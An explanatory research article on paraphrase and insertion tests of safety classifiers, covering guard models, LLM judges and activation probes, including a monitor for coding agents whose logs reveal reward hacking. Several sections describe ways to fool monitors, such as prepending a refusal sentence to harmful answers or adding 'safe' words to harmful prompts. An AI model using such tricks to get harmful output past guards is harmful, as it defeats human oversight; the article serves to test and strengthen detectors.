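# Paraphrase Tests of Safety Classifiers: Does a Detector Depend on Wording?

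## What is a paraphrase test of a safety classifier?

A safety classifier, or detector, reads a text, or a language model's internal state while the model processes that text, and flags unsafe content or behaviour. Operators use classifiers to screen requests to chatbots, the chatbots' answers, and the logs of AI agents. A paraphrase test checks whether a classifier's verdict depends on wording. The tester rewrites a text to remove certain words while keeping its content, runs the classifier on both versions, and compares the verdicts.

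Paraphrase tests are useful because certain words often appear with the content a classifier is meant to detect. An agent that has run into a problem often writes "wait" or "however", and a model that refuses a request often writes "I cannot". A classifier can therefore score well on ordinary test data by detecting these words rather than the content itself, as long as the two occur together.

### Detectors, scores and thresholds

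Three kinds of detector matter here. A guard model, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a written definition along with the text and returns a verdict. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) built one in *Strained Coherence* to find places where a coding agent names a conflict and continues without resolving it. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran guards and probes on the same requests, and one of the probes used only the activations at the request's last token. Because activations are computed from the words of the text, rewording it can change a probe's output too.

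A safety classifier usually reaches its verdict by comparing a score with a threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, represent a guard model as a function G, where G(x) is the probability that response x is safe, and set the threshold at 0.5. Many other detectors use higher scores to mean unsafe. The operator chooses the threshold. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1%. A judge that answers only yes or no has no apparent threshold, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked each judge for a graded score and applied a threshold themselves.

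A classifier's verdict changes only when its score crosses the threshold, so a paraphrase can change the score a lot without changing the verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.98 to 0.60 leaves the verdict unchanged, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it.

A detector's construct is the property it is meant to measure. Construct validity, a term Chen and colleagues borrow from measurement theory, concerns whether an instrument measures that property or merely something correlated with it. A surface cue is a feature of wording or form that can change while the content relevant to the verdict stays the same, so what counts as one depends on the construct. For example, making a casual message formal should not affect a verdict on whether its claims go beyond the evidence, but it may well reverse a verdict on tone. The size of an edit does not determine whether it is a paraphrase,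 since swapping "some" for "all" can change the right verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it the same. The tester therefore has to state the construct before deciding which edits count as paraphrases.

### The test in four steps

1. Take texts with known verdicts: the detector's own verdict on each original and, where human labels exist, the correct one.
2. Rewrite each text so that a named cue goes and the content stays.
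3. Run the same detector again, with the same threshold and, for a judge, the same instructions.
4. Compare the verdicts pair by pair, each original against its own rewrite.

The pairing in the last step is easy to skip, but without it the test can miss verdicts that depend on wording. Suppose a detector flags 50 texts out of 100 before the rewrite and 50 after it. Ten texts may have lost their flag while ten others gained one, in which case 20 verdicts depended on the wording even though the totals match. Each of these changes is called a label flip.

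The comparison does not need correct labels, so a tester can use unlabelled text, an advantage that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *Beyond Accuracy*. However, the result measures only stability. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark that asks LLM judges the same question in two phrasings. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict to both phrasings of every item gets the top score of 1.0, by design. A tester who has the correct verdicts can also check whether a stable detector is accurate.

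As a harmless example, suppose the construct is shortage, so the detector should flag any text that describes having less of something than the task requires.

- Sentence A: "The recipe calls for two eggs; however, the carton holds one."
- Sentence B: "The recipe calls for two eggs. The carton holds one."
- Sentence C: "The recipe calls for two eggs. The carton holds twelve."

Sentence B paraphrases A. It drops the discourse marker, but the cook is still an egg short. Sentence C differs from B by one word, and the cook is no longer short an egg. Three imaginary detectors would handle these sentences as follows.

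| Detector | A (with "however") | B (without it) | C (twelve eggs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the two quantities | flag | flag | no flag |
| Looks for "however" | flag | no flag | no flag |
| Flags every text | flag | flag | flag |

Comparing A with B exposes a detector that relies on a particular word, because it stops flagging the text when that word is gone. The tester needs C to expose a detector that flags everything.

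An LLM judge reads both the item to be judged and the instructions for judging it, and a tester can reword either one. *JudgeSense* rewords only the instructions. So does *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tests safety judges on rewritten policies. When the policy changed from strict to lenient, almost all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as expected. But verdicts also changed when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. This instability is a fault in the judge's set-up, and it doesn't show whether the judge relies on words such as "however" in the texts it judges.

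### Invariance and sensitivity

The step from A to B is an invariance test, in which the wording changes and the verdict should stay the same. The step from B to C is a sensitivity test, in which the content changes and the verdict should too. Chen and colleagues quantify both. Here J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the text after an edit.

- Invariance, S, is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit preserves the construct.
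- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

A judge that returns the same verdict for every input has S = 1 and R = 0, because neither paraphrases nor changes of content affect its answer. A judge that reverses its verdict whenever the text is edited has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, yet each averages 0.5 across the two scores, which is why Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both. They also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so a high score on one places no limit on the other. Their proof relies on an artificial judge that treats an input differently according to how an editor produced it. No real detector works like that, but the proof is still a valid warning about what an invariance score can imply.

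Any detector that uses a score becomes a constant detector, giving every input the same verdict, if the operator moves the threshold far enough, and at least one commercial product has come close. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested a moderation tool called SiftNinja that classified 86.6% of non-hateful sentences correctly but only 9.0% of hateful ones. It called about nine sentences in ten harmless, whether or not they were hateful. If it had labelled each hateful sentence at random at those rates, its verdicts on two wordings of the same sentence would still have agreed 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). Such a detector would look fairly robust on a paraphrase test alone. Pinneri and Louizos found a related problem with guard models, where one training method seemed to make verdicts steadier partly by pushing every score towards "safe".

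Chen and colleagues measured invariance and sensitivity in seven LLM judges that assessed whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. At settings where invariance was at least 0.90, the judges scored 0.945 for invariance, so they nearly always kept their verdict when the right answer stayed the same. They scored 0.319 for sensitivity, which means they changed their verdict less than a third of the time when the right answer changed. Scientific overclaiming is not a safety category, and the gap could be smaller where the violation is blatant.

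Evidence from work closer to safety is thin, but it also suggests that both tests are needed. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a tool that generates paraphrases and layout changes, as well as edits that reverse the correct verdict. For one of their four benchmarks, they edited sixteen transcripts of agents handling harmful tasks so that each would violate the scoring rubric. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, missed five of the violations, giving the expected verdict on 68.75% of the transcripts. The other three judges missed two each. With only sixteen transcripts, one verdict changes a judge's score by about six percentage points, so the ranking of the judges means little. It is more useful to know that all four judges missed some planted violations, which paraphrases alone could not have shown.

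### Where the method comes from

Software engineers were the first to face the problem behind paraphrase tests. They often don't know what a program's correct output should be, but they can still test the program if they know how two of its outputs should relate. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37.4 degrees can check that the program returns the same value for 142.6 degrees. Engineers call this metamorphic testing.

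An early influential study of sensitivity in language processing was *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers paid people to revise film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. A recurrent neural network trained on the original reviews was 79.3% accurate on the originals but only 55.7% accurate on the revisions, not far above chance. It had learned in part from features that correlate with a verdict on a film, such as its genre. When trained on both sets together, it reached 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy when trained only on the originals.

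Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to use position instead of shape. A test set with the same placement cannot reveal this, because position still predicts the right answer, but once the shapes move, the network can only guess. A familiar example from photographs is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

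Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method tests for these concerns systematically. It treats the model as a black box and applies three types of test to each of a list of linguistic abilities. The simplest type uses short sentences with known labels. The other two, invariance tests and "directional expectation" tests, come from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not affect a sentiment score, but Google's commercial model failed on 20.8% of such cases. In a directional expectation test, the output should move a particular way. Adding an insult should not make a tweet more positive, for example, and by the test's margin the same model failed on 34.6% of cases. On a task that asks whether two questions are duplicates, replacing words with synonyms changed the answer of two research models in about 13% of cases.

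HateCheck applied the approach to detectors of harmful content. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 functional tests. Eighteen use hateful statements, and eleven use harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones, such as a denial that any member of a group deserves to die. Google Jigsaw's Perspective, the strongest of the four systems overall, recognised 98.6% of plain statements of hatred but correctly classified only 3.8% of such denials as harmless, so it was evidently responding to the vocabulary. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages.

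Research on metamorphic testing continues. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, apply synonym replacement and negation to a sentiment classifier. The synonym replacements are a small invariance test, and the negations are a small sensitivity test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses seven metamorphic relations to check whether language models are consistently safe, and proposes instead to derive tests from the safety claims in a model's documentation.

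### A different question: the worst possible rewording

Researchers who study attacks also reword inputs and check whether the verdict changes, so their work is easy to confuse with a paraphrase test. But they want to know whether any change can cause an error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the standard formula for image classifiers: for each input, take the most damaging change within a size limit, count a failure if that change produces a wrong label, and average over the inputs. In a paraphrase test, the tester fixes the rewriting procedure in advance, aims it at a named cue, and counts how often the verdict changes, without searching for the most damaging rewrite.

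A paraphrase test and an attack can give very different results for the same detector. If each ordinary rewording of a text has an independent 1% chance of flipping the verdict, the detector will score 99% stability on a paraphrase test, but someone who tries a hundred rewordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Anyone who expects determined attackers needs the 63% figure. The 99% figure is the better guide to whether the detector's record on everyday text depends on a particular word. A successful attack proves that some weakness exists, but it doesn't show which cue is responsible or how often it matters in normal use.

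Robustness to worst-case changes does not ensure sensitivity either. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its verdict on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. They then made changes within that limit that turned one digit into another to human eyes. On the images they edited by hand, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time, because it kept its verdict, as guaranteed, where it should have changed it.

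## How do surface cues get into a detector, and how are they found?

Training on labelled examples adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The loss does not depend on how the detector arrived at an output, so if a phrase occurs under only one label in the training data, the detector can lower the loss just as well by responding to the phrase as by responding to the content.

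A detector often learns the stock phrase first, because a few stock sentences are easier to learn than harmful content in all its forms. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why the detector can then keep relying on the phrase. Suppose a detector gives an example a probability p of being harmful, and the example's label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Under the usual training loss, cross-entropy, the example's correction to the detector is proportional to the gap between p and y. For a harmless example, a detector that starts at p = 0.5 has a gap of 0.5. Once it has learned from the stock phrase to output 0.01, the gap is fifty times smaller, so the detector learns little more about content from that example. The paper illustrates this with a small network that separates two classes of points on a plane. A slight shift of the points made horizontal position sufficient to separate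 the classes, and the network then ignored vertical position, which it had used before.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies the same idea to the safety training of reasoning models. Words such as "exploit" are common in requests a model should refuse but also occur in innocent ones. The paper offers this idea as an intuitive explanation of its training curves, not a proof. A detector can learn both the wording and the content, so the practical question is how far its verdicts depend on the wording.

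### A refusal that makes a harmful answer look safe

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a clear case in the training data of guard models. Developers often get their harmless example responses from a safety-trained model and their harmful ones from a model without such training. The safety-trained model tends to refuse harmful prompts, so refusals accumulate under the harmless label. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

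| Response | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

A rule that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right on 89% of these responses. GR-Train, the training data for a guard called GuardReasoner, is almost as lopsided. Only 114 of its 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful, and the same rule would be right on 93% of its responses.

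However, a response can contain a refusal and still be harmful, for example if it declines in one sentence and gives the harmful information in the next. Feng and colleagues created such responses by adding a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to harmful responses from WildGuard's test set without changing the original words. When the refusal came at the start, WildGuard-7B changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the harmful responses.

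That figure is a detection failure rate, which Feng and colleagues define as follows:

detection failure rate = (harmful responses that the guard flags in their original form but stops flagging after at least one of three refusal sentences) ÷ (all harmful responses)

The failure rate's denominator includes harmful responses that the guard missed from the start. WildGuard-7B originally flagged 67.4% of the 282 harmful responses, so its failure rate could not have exceeded 67.4%. It stopped flagging about 56% of the responses it had originally caught. Including the original misses makes a guard that catches little look better, since few of its correct verdicts can change.

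### Why the control sentences matter

An added refusal could flip a verdict just by making the response longer or changing how it opens, and some scores are so close to the threshold that almost any edit would move them across it. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals, such as "The capital of France is Paris." These controls flipped WildGuard-7B's verdict on only 0.7% of harmful responses, so nearly all of the 37.7% is due to the refusal. For some of the other eight guards, the controls considerably change how much of the effect can be attributed to the refusal. The figures below are detection failure rates on the same test set, with the added sentence at the start.

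| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
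| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Unrelated sentences flip the Llama Nemotron guard almost as often as refusals do (last column), so its flips are not good evidence of even a mild refusal shortcut. For the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the rate with refusals is about two percentage points above the control, or roughly six responses, which is weak evidence that refusals in particular affect them at this position.

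Feng and colleagues also put the refusals in the middle and at the end of the response. WildGuard-7B's failure rate was 18.9% in the middle and 19.6% at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B did worst with the refusal at the end, at 23.8%. On a second test set, from Aegis2, WildGuard-7B's failure rate was 59.4% with the refusal at the end. The reported controls cover only the start of the response on the first test set, so an unknown share of these other failures may be flips that any added sentence would cause.

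The effect grew as the added words came closer to a full refusal. The fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none of WildGuard-7B's verdicts, "I cannot" flipped 4.6%, "I cannot fulfill" 10.0%, and the whole sentence 21.4%. An apology in front of the sentence raised the rate to 37.7%. Other phrasings of a refusal also flipped verdicts, at varying rates. The guard therefore responds to something more general than a single word, so replacing "cannot" with "am unable to" would probably leave most of the cue in place.

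After a refusal is added to a response, a guard may stop labeling the response harmful while still labeling it as complying with the request. Feng and colleagues checked for this using WildGuard-7B, which also labels whether a response is a refusal. When an added refusal flipped the harm verdict, the refusal label changed too in 61.6% of cases, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Many of the flips therefore can't be explained by the guard mistaking the whole response for a refusal.

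### How strong is the link to the training data?

The guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train exceed their controls by 10 to 37 percentage points, while the two Aegis2 guards exceed theirs by less than two. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which offer a different kind of help or explain the danger instead of just refusing. These do not supply the missing combination of a refusal with harmful content, but they may help by giving the guard harmless examples that it cannot recognise by looking for a stock refusal. In WildGuardMix, by contrast, refusals make up 82% of the harmless responses to harmful prompts.

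This pattern supports the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A better test would be to train the same guard twice, once on the original data and once with harmful refusals added. Feng and colleagues instead reduced the effect by switching off a small set of components inside the guards.

### What insertion can show and removal cannot

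Inserting the cue works better here than removing it would have. WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals to edit, and a genuine refusal has little content left without its refusal wording. Insertion also keeps every original word in place, so nobody has to judge whether a rewrite preserved the harmful content.

Insertion can also reveal a cue that triggers the detector independently of the content. Suppose a shortage detector flags any text that describes a real shortage or contains the word "however". Removing "however" from a text about a missing egg has no effect, because the shortage alone triggers the flag. Adding "however" to a text about a full carton reveals the shortcut, because the detector then flags a text with no shortage.

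But inserting a cue doesn't show how many of a detector's everyday verdicts depend on it. Harmful answers that contain a refusal may be rare in ordinary traffic. If so, the cue would cause few errors there, even if it causes many on edited texts. Removing the cue from ordinary flagged texts tests directly how often everyday verdicts depend on it.

### Single words that stand in for danger

Shortcuts can also form around individual words in users' prompts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word in a guard's training data was associated with each label, using local mutual information:

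LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the probability that word w and label y occur together, which gives common words more weight. The logarithm is positive when the label is more frequent among examples containing the word than in all the data. In WildGuard's training data, the five items most associated with "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts were typically questions and harmful ones were typically commands, so the form of a sentence predicted its label.

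To see whether guards had picked this up, Tasawong and colleagues listed random words from the hundred most associated with "harmful", without forming sentences or requests. WildGuard and a second guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged longer lists more often than shorter ones, and these lists more often than lists of arbitrary words. The researchers then added words associated with "safe" to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard eventually missed 135 of them and WildGuard missed 20. Based on their recall on the same benchmark, NemoGuard would have missed about 40 without the added words, and WildGuard about 5. The increase is substantial for NemoGuard and small for WildGuard.

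WildGuard's mistakes on ordinary test sets fit the same explanation. In its training data, words associated with "safe" made up 33% of the average safe prompt. In the safe prompts of XSTest, a set built to catch excessive caution, the share is 29%, and 98.4% of the prompts WildGuard flagged in that set were harmful. In OR-Bench the share is 15%, and only 39.9% of the flagged prompts were harmful. The two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so this comparison is only suggestive.

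Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroyed its meaning but kept its vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, the correction for harm-associated words raised average precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches, from 93.6% to 86.3%. These words had been causing false alarms but also helping the guard catch harmful prompts.

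Filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process, have a similar weakness. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that such filters reacted to trigger words like "ignore" in harmless sentences, and introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing these words. More recent guards vary. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate of a guard called Granite rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, or four prompts. ShieldGemma flagged none, but this may be partly because it rarely flags anything, as it had the lowest average recall (66.2%) of the six guards that Tasawong and colleagues tested.

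### What a word counter can reveal

Outside researchers often can't access a detector's training data, but they can still check how much of a test could be passed on wording alone. They train a lexical baseline, a classifier that only counts words, on the same kind of examples and compare its score with the detector's. A related check withholds the part of the input that the task is supposed to be about.

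*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) provides an early example. It tested whether the language model BERT could choose which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. BERT's best run was 77% accurate, three points below the average for untrained people. When Niven and Kao withheld the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to judge, BERT's best run still reached 71%.

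The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. This cue is too weak to explain BERT's score, because a rule that chose the assumption with "not" when only one had it, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 57% of the time. On the test items the rule would barely beat chance, since the assumption with "not" was correct only 52% of the time. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

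They dealt with all of these cues at once by adding a second version of each item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each assumption was right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone could not predict the correct answer. BERT's best run fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious requests from the activations of seven language models at the last token of each request. On held-out requests from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur under each label, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, mostly above 95%.

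Four further tests suggest that the probes had learned more about the form of the requests than about their harmfulness.

- **New datasets.** On two collections of malicious requests from other sources, the probes recognised between 0% and 43%.
- **Harmless content in the same form.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with something innocent and kept the grammar. The probes correctly called only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions harmless.
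- **Harmless content in a new form.** GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original pattern. The probes now classified 83% to 100% correctly.
- **Alarming vocabulary.** On harmless XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The second test is a sensitivity test, and the probes failed it badly. The third is harder to interpret. The probes also called most unfamiliar malicious requests harmless, so they may treat anything unlike their malicious training examples as harmless. If so, they would get reworded harmless text right by default. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the probes still caught the malicious originals after paraphrasing. When they asked three of the language models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the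 models could evidently make a distinction that the probes had failed to pick up.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in the AUROC of probes, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after highly predictive words were removed. Losing evidence alone should lower a probe's AUROC only to about 0.5, which is chance. Below 0.10, the probe nearly always scored malicious texts lower than harmless ones, so the removal must have had another effect. It may have made the malicious texts look like typical harmless ones.

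### What a tie with a word counter means

When a word counter matches a detector on a test set, the result does not show whether the detector is also counting words. *ObserverBench* (2026) discarded one of its own test sets for this reason. The set was meant to separate unsafe assistance from harmless discussion of the same security topics, but a word counter and an activation probe both solved it. The probe's success was therefore no evidence that it had found anything beyond vocabulary, and more examples of the same kind would not have changed that.

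The problem is common in published benchmarks. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined seven benchmarks that test whether a detector can apply a written rule to a case. On four of them, a word counter that was not given the rule reached an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. They trace this to writers knowing the label before they write the text, because the label then tends to show in their choice of words.

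Word counters do not always perform best. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that one reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection, but only 0.83 on sentiment, where a method based on activations reached 0.97. A method that treats words separately fails on phrases like "not bad". Averages can also hide large differences between datasets. Sadhu and colleagues tested their own probe on eleven datasets, each time leaving the target dataset out of training, and its mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as the word counter's. But on one set of compliance cases the probe scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word counter 0.865. A baseline is therefore most informative when the tester reports it separately for each dataset, including some that neither method was trained on.

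### The order of work

These methods are best used in order, starting with an audit of the training data if the developer has released it. A simple count of phrases by label would have revealed the refusal problem in WildGuardMix before anyone ran a guard. The next step is to run a word counter on the test set, as Pandya and colleagues did for their detector of ignored conflicts. The words it weights most heavily are cues the detector may depend on.

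The third step is to insert or edit the suspected cue, with controls, because a word can be on that list without affecting the detector's verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, show how misleading a correlation can be. They studied language models that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. In one benchmark, a tag marks text from outside sources. Among safe actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of those with the tag in their history and 0.4% of those without it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap was 10.5 percentage points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then renamed the tag in 64 cases, half of them safe, and ran each version three times. Haiku's blocking rate fell by 8.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a control edit that changed only the spacing. Luna's rate did not change.

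Rewording comes last because it takes the most work and is the easiest to dispute. Even renaming the tag may have changed the content, since the new name described the text as untrusted and the old one did not. A full paraphrase changes many more words, and any of those changes could also affect the content. The earlier steps reduce the work by showing which words the paraphrase needs to remove.

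## Did a detector of ignored conflicts survive the removal of words such as "however"?

Pandya and colleagues reworded some of the coding agents' records that their detector of ignored conflicts had flagged. The detector passed because it still flagged all eight reworded texts, but the test was small and lacked several controls. A word counter also predicted failure about as well as the detector did.

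### The pattern and an example

Pandya and colleagues call the pattern strained coherence: an agent explicitly states a conflict in its reasoning, then takes an action that doesn't resolve it. The conflict may be between a command's output and the agent's plan, for example, or between two of the agent's own conclusions. An agent resolves a conflict if it gathers information that could settle it, argues for one side, or changes its plan to accommodate both sides.

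The definition excludes some similar behaviour. An agent that doubts whether a software library will work, but tries it as the best available option, doesn't count because it has resolved its uncertainty by committing to a choice. An agent that admits an approach has failed and tries a genuinely different one doesn't count either. Nor does an agent that breaks a rule without noticing, because it hasn't acknowledged any conflict.

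The pattern matters for safety because it overlaps with reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success instead of the goal behind it. If the agent writes that the two differ and games the measure anyway, a monitor can find evidence of this in the agent's log.

The main example comes from a task by Gabriel Dreiman. An agent receives a dataset and must recover the Bayesian network that produced it. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. According to the instructions, the network has six arrows and the variable U has no parents, meaning no arrow points to it. The agent ran the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence in the data. The algorithm returned six arrows, two of which pointed to U. The agent wrote, "This contradicts the constraint that U has no parents." It then wrote code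 that reversed both arrows, and the run failed.

Pandya and colleagues count this as strained coherence because the agent changed the diagram to fit the rule without asking why the PC algorithm's output had violated it. A hidden common cause or too little data could have caused the violation. The algorithm also infers some arrows from others, so two wrong arrows at U could mean that more were wrong elsewhere.

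Still, the example is debatable. The instructions give U's lack of parents as a fact, which is a good argument for reversing the arrows. Pandya and colleagues also describe a second mistake in the same run, which could have caused the failure by itself. The instructions allowed the agent to use alphabetical order to settle arrows whose direction was unclear, but it applied that rule to every remaining arrow. Pandya and colleagues call the reversal the agent's next action, yet they list the acknowledgement at step 19 and the reversal at step 45, and they don't describe the steps in between. The example matters more because it is one of three examples of the pattern in the detector's prompt.

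### The judge and the 44 runs

The detector is an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose prompt contains the definition of an ignored conflict, the exclusions and worked examples. It reads an agent's trajectory, which is the record of the agent's reasoning, commands and command outputs. For each suspected case, it returns a span that contains quotes of the acknowledgement and the action, the type of conflict, and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

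The main dataset contains 44 runs by an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Pandya and colleagues started 53 runs, but 29 crashed because of technical faults, and a second attempt recovered 20 of those. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has a test suite that checks the result, so a run failed if its work did not pass the tests.

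The judge flagged 16 of the 44 runs, and 15 of those failed (94%). Of the 28 runs it did not flag, 13 failed (46%). If flags were unrelated to failure, a gap this large would arise about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The judge's prompt included three examples of the pattern, all from flagged runs in this set that failed. Without them, 12 of 13 flagged runs failed, and the gap shrinks from 47 to 46 percentage points.

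In the flagged runs that failed, the first flag typically appeared 84% of the way through, with nine steps left. A monitor could use that flag to stop the run, but this would save little computing time.

### How close the word counter came

The word counter counts discourse markers such as "however", "but", "wait" and "contradicts" in the agent's reasoning, and marks the half of the runs with the most markers as risky. Pandya and colleagues also tried simpler measures and a generic judge, which was the same Claude model asked only how coherent the reasoning was. The last column gives the gaps for a second agent, built on Gemma4-31B.

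| Method | Failures among risky runs (Qwen) | Failures among other runs (Qwen) | Gap, Qwen | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained-coherence judge | 15 of 16 | 13 of 28 | 47 points | 20 points |
| Word counter | 19 of 21 | 9 of 23 | 51 points | 21 points |
| Generic judge | 26 of 38 | 2 of 6 | 35 points | 20 points |
| Number of steps | 16 of 21 | 12 of 23 | 24 points | −6 points |
| Number of tool errors | 10 of 13 | 18 of 31 | 19 points | 18 points |

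The word counter's gap is slightly larger than the judge's. Pandya and colleagues consider this comparison misleading because the counter marked 21 runs as risky and the judge only 16. When they took only the 16 runs with the most markers, 14 had failed, compared with 15 of the judge's 16. This cutoff is unfavorable to the counter, though, because the next five runs on its list all failed.

The link between such words and failure is plausible. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", in incorrect reasoning than in correct reasoning. But individual markers are a crude sign of conflict. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the example "x is positive but less than 1", which contains a marker but no change of mind. A sentence can also report that a result violates a constraint without using a marker. *Beyond the Commitment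 Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after a model had settled on its answer.

The judge and the counter each flagged 16 runs. They had ten of these in common, all of which failed. The six runs that only the judge flagged had a median of 4.5 markers, and five of them failed. The six that only the counter flagged had a median of 43.5 markers, and four of them failed. So the judge was not simply counting markers, but it could still depend on them, because a single "contradicts" might be enough for the judge to flag a run.

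### How much depends on the amount of reasoning

The judge can find an acknowledged conflict only if the agent's reasoning is visible. Pandya and colleagues divided the Qwen runs into thirds by the length of their reasoning text. The gap between flagged and unflagged runs was 40 points in each of the top two thirds, but −31 points in the bottom third. They describe the overall gap of 47 points as a weighted average of the three, but no weighted average of 40, 40 and −31 can exceed 40. The overall gap is larger because both flags and failures were more common in runs with more reasoning.

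Their rounded percentages fit only one set of counts:

| Length of reasoning | Flagged runs that failed | Unflagged runs that failed | All runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 843 characters | 0 of 1 | 4 of 13 | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| 912 characters or more | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Length alone therefore separates the runs by 51 points, as much as the word counter does. The counter uses the total number of markers, not their density, so longer reasoning raises its count, and much of its success may come from length.

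The judge predicted failure somewhat better than length did. Among the 30 runs with more reasoning, every flagged run failed, compared with 60% of the unflagged ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This is modest evidence that the judge detects something beyond length, although it rests on only six runs that passed.

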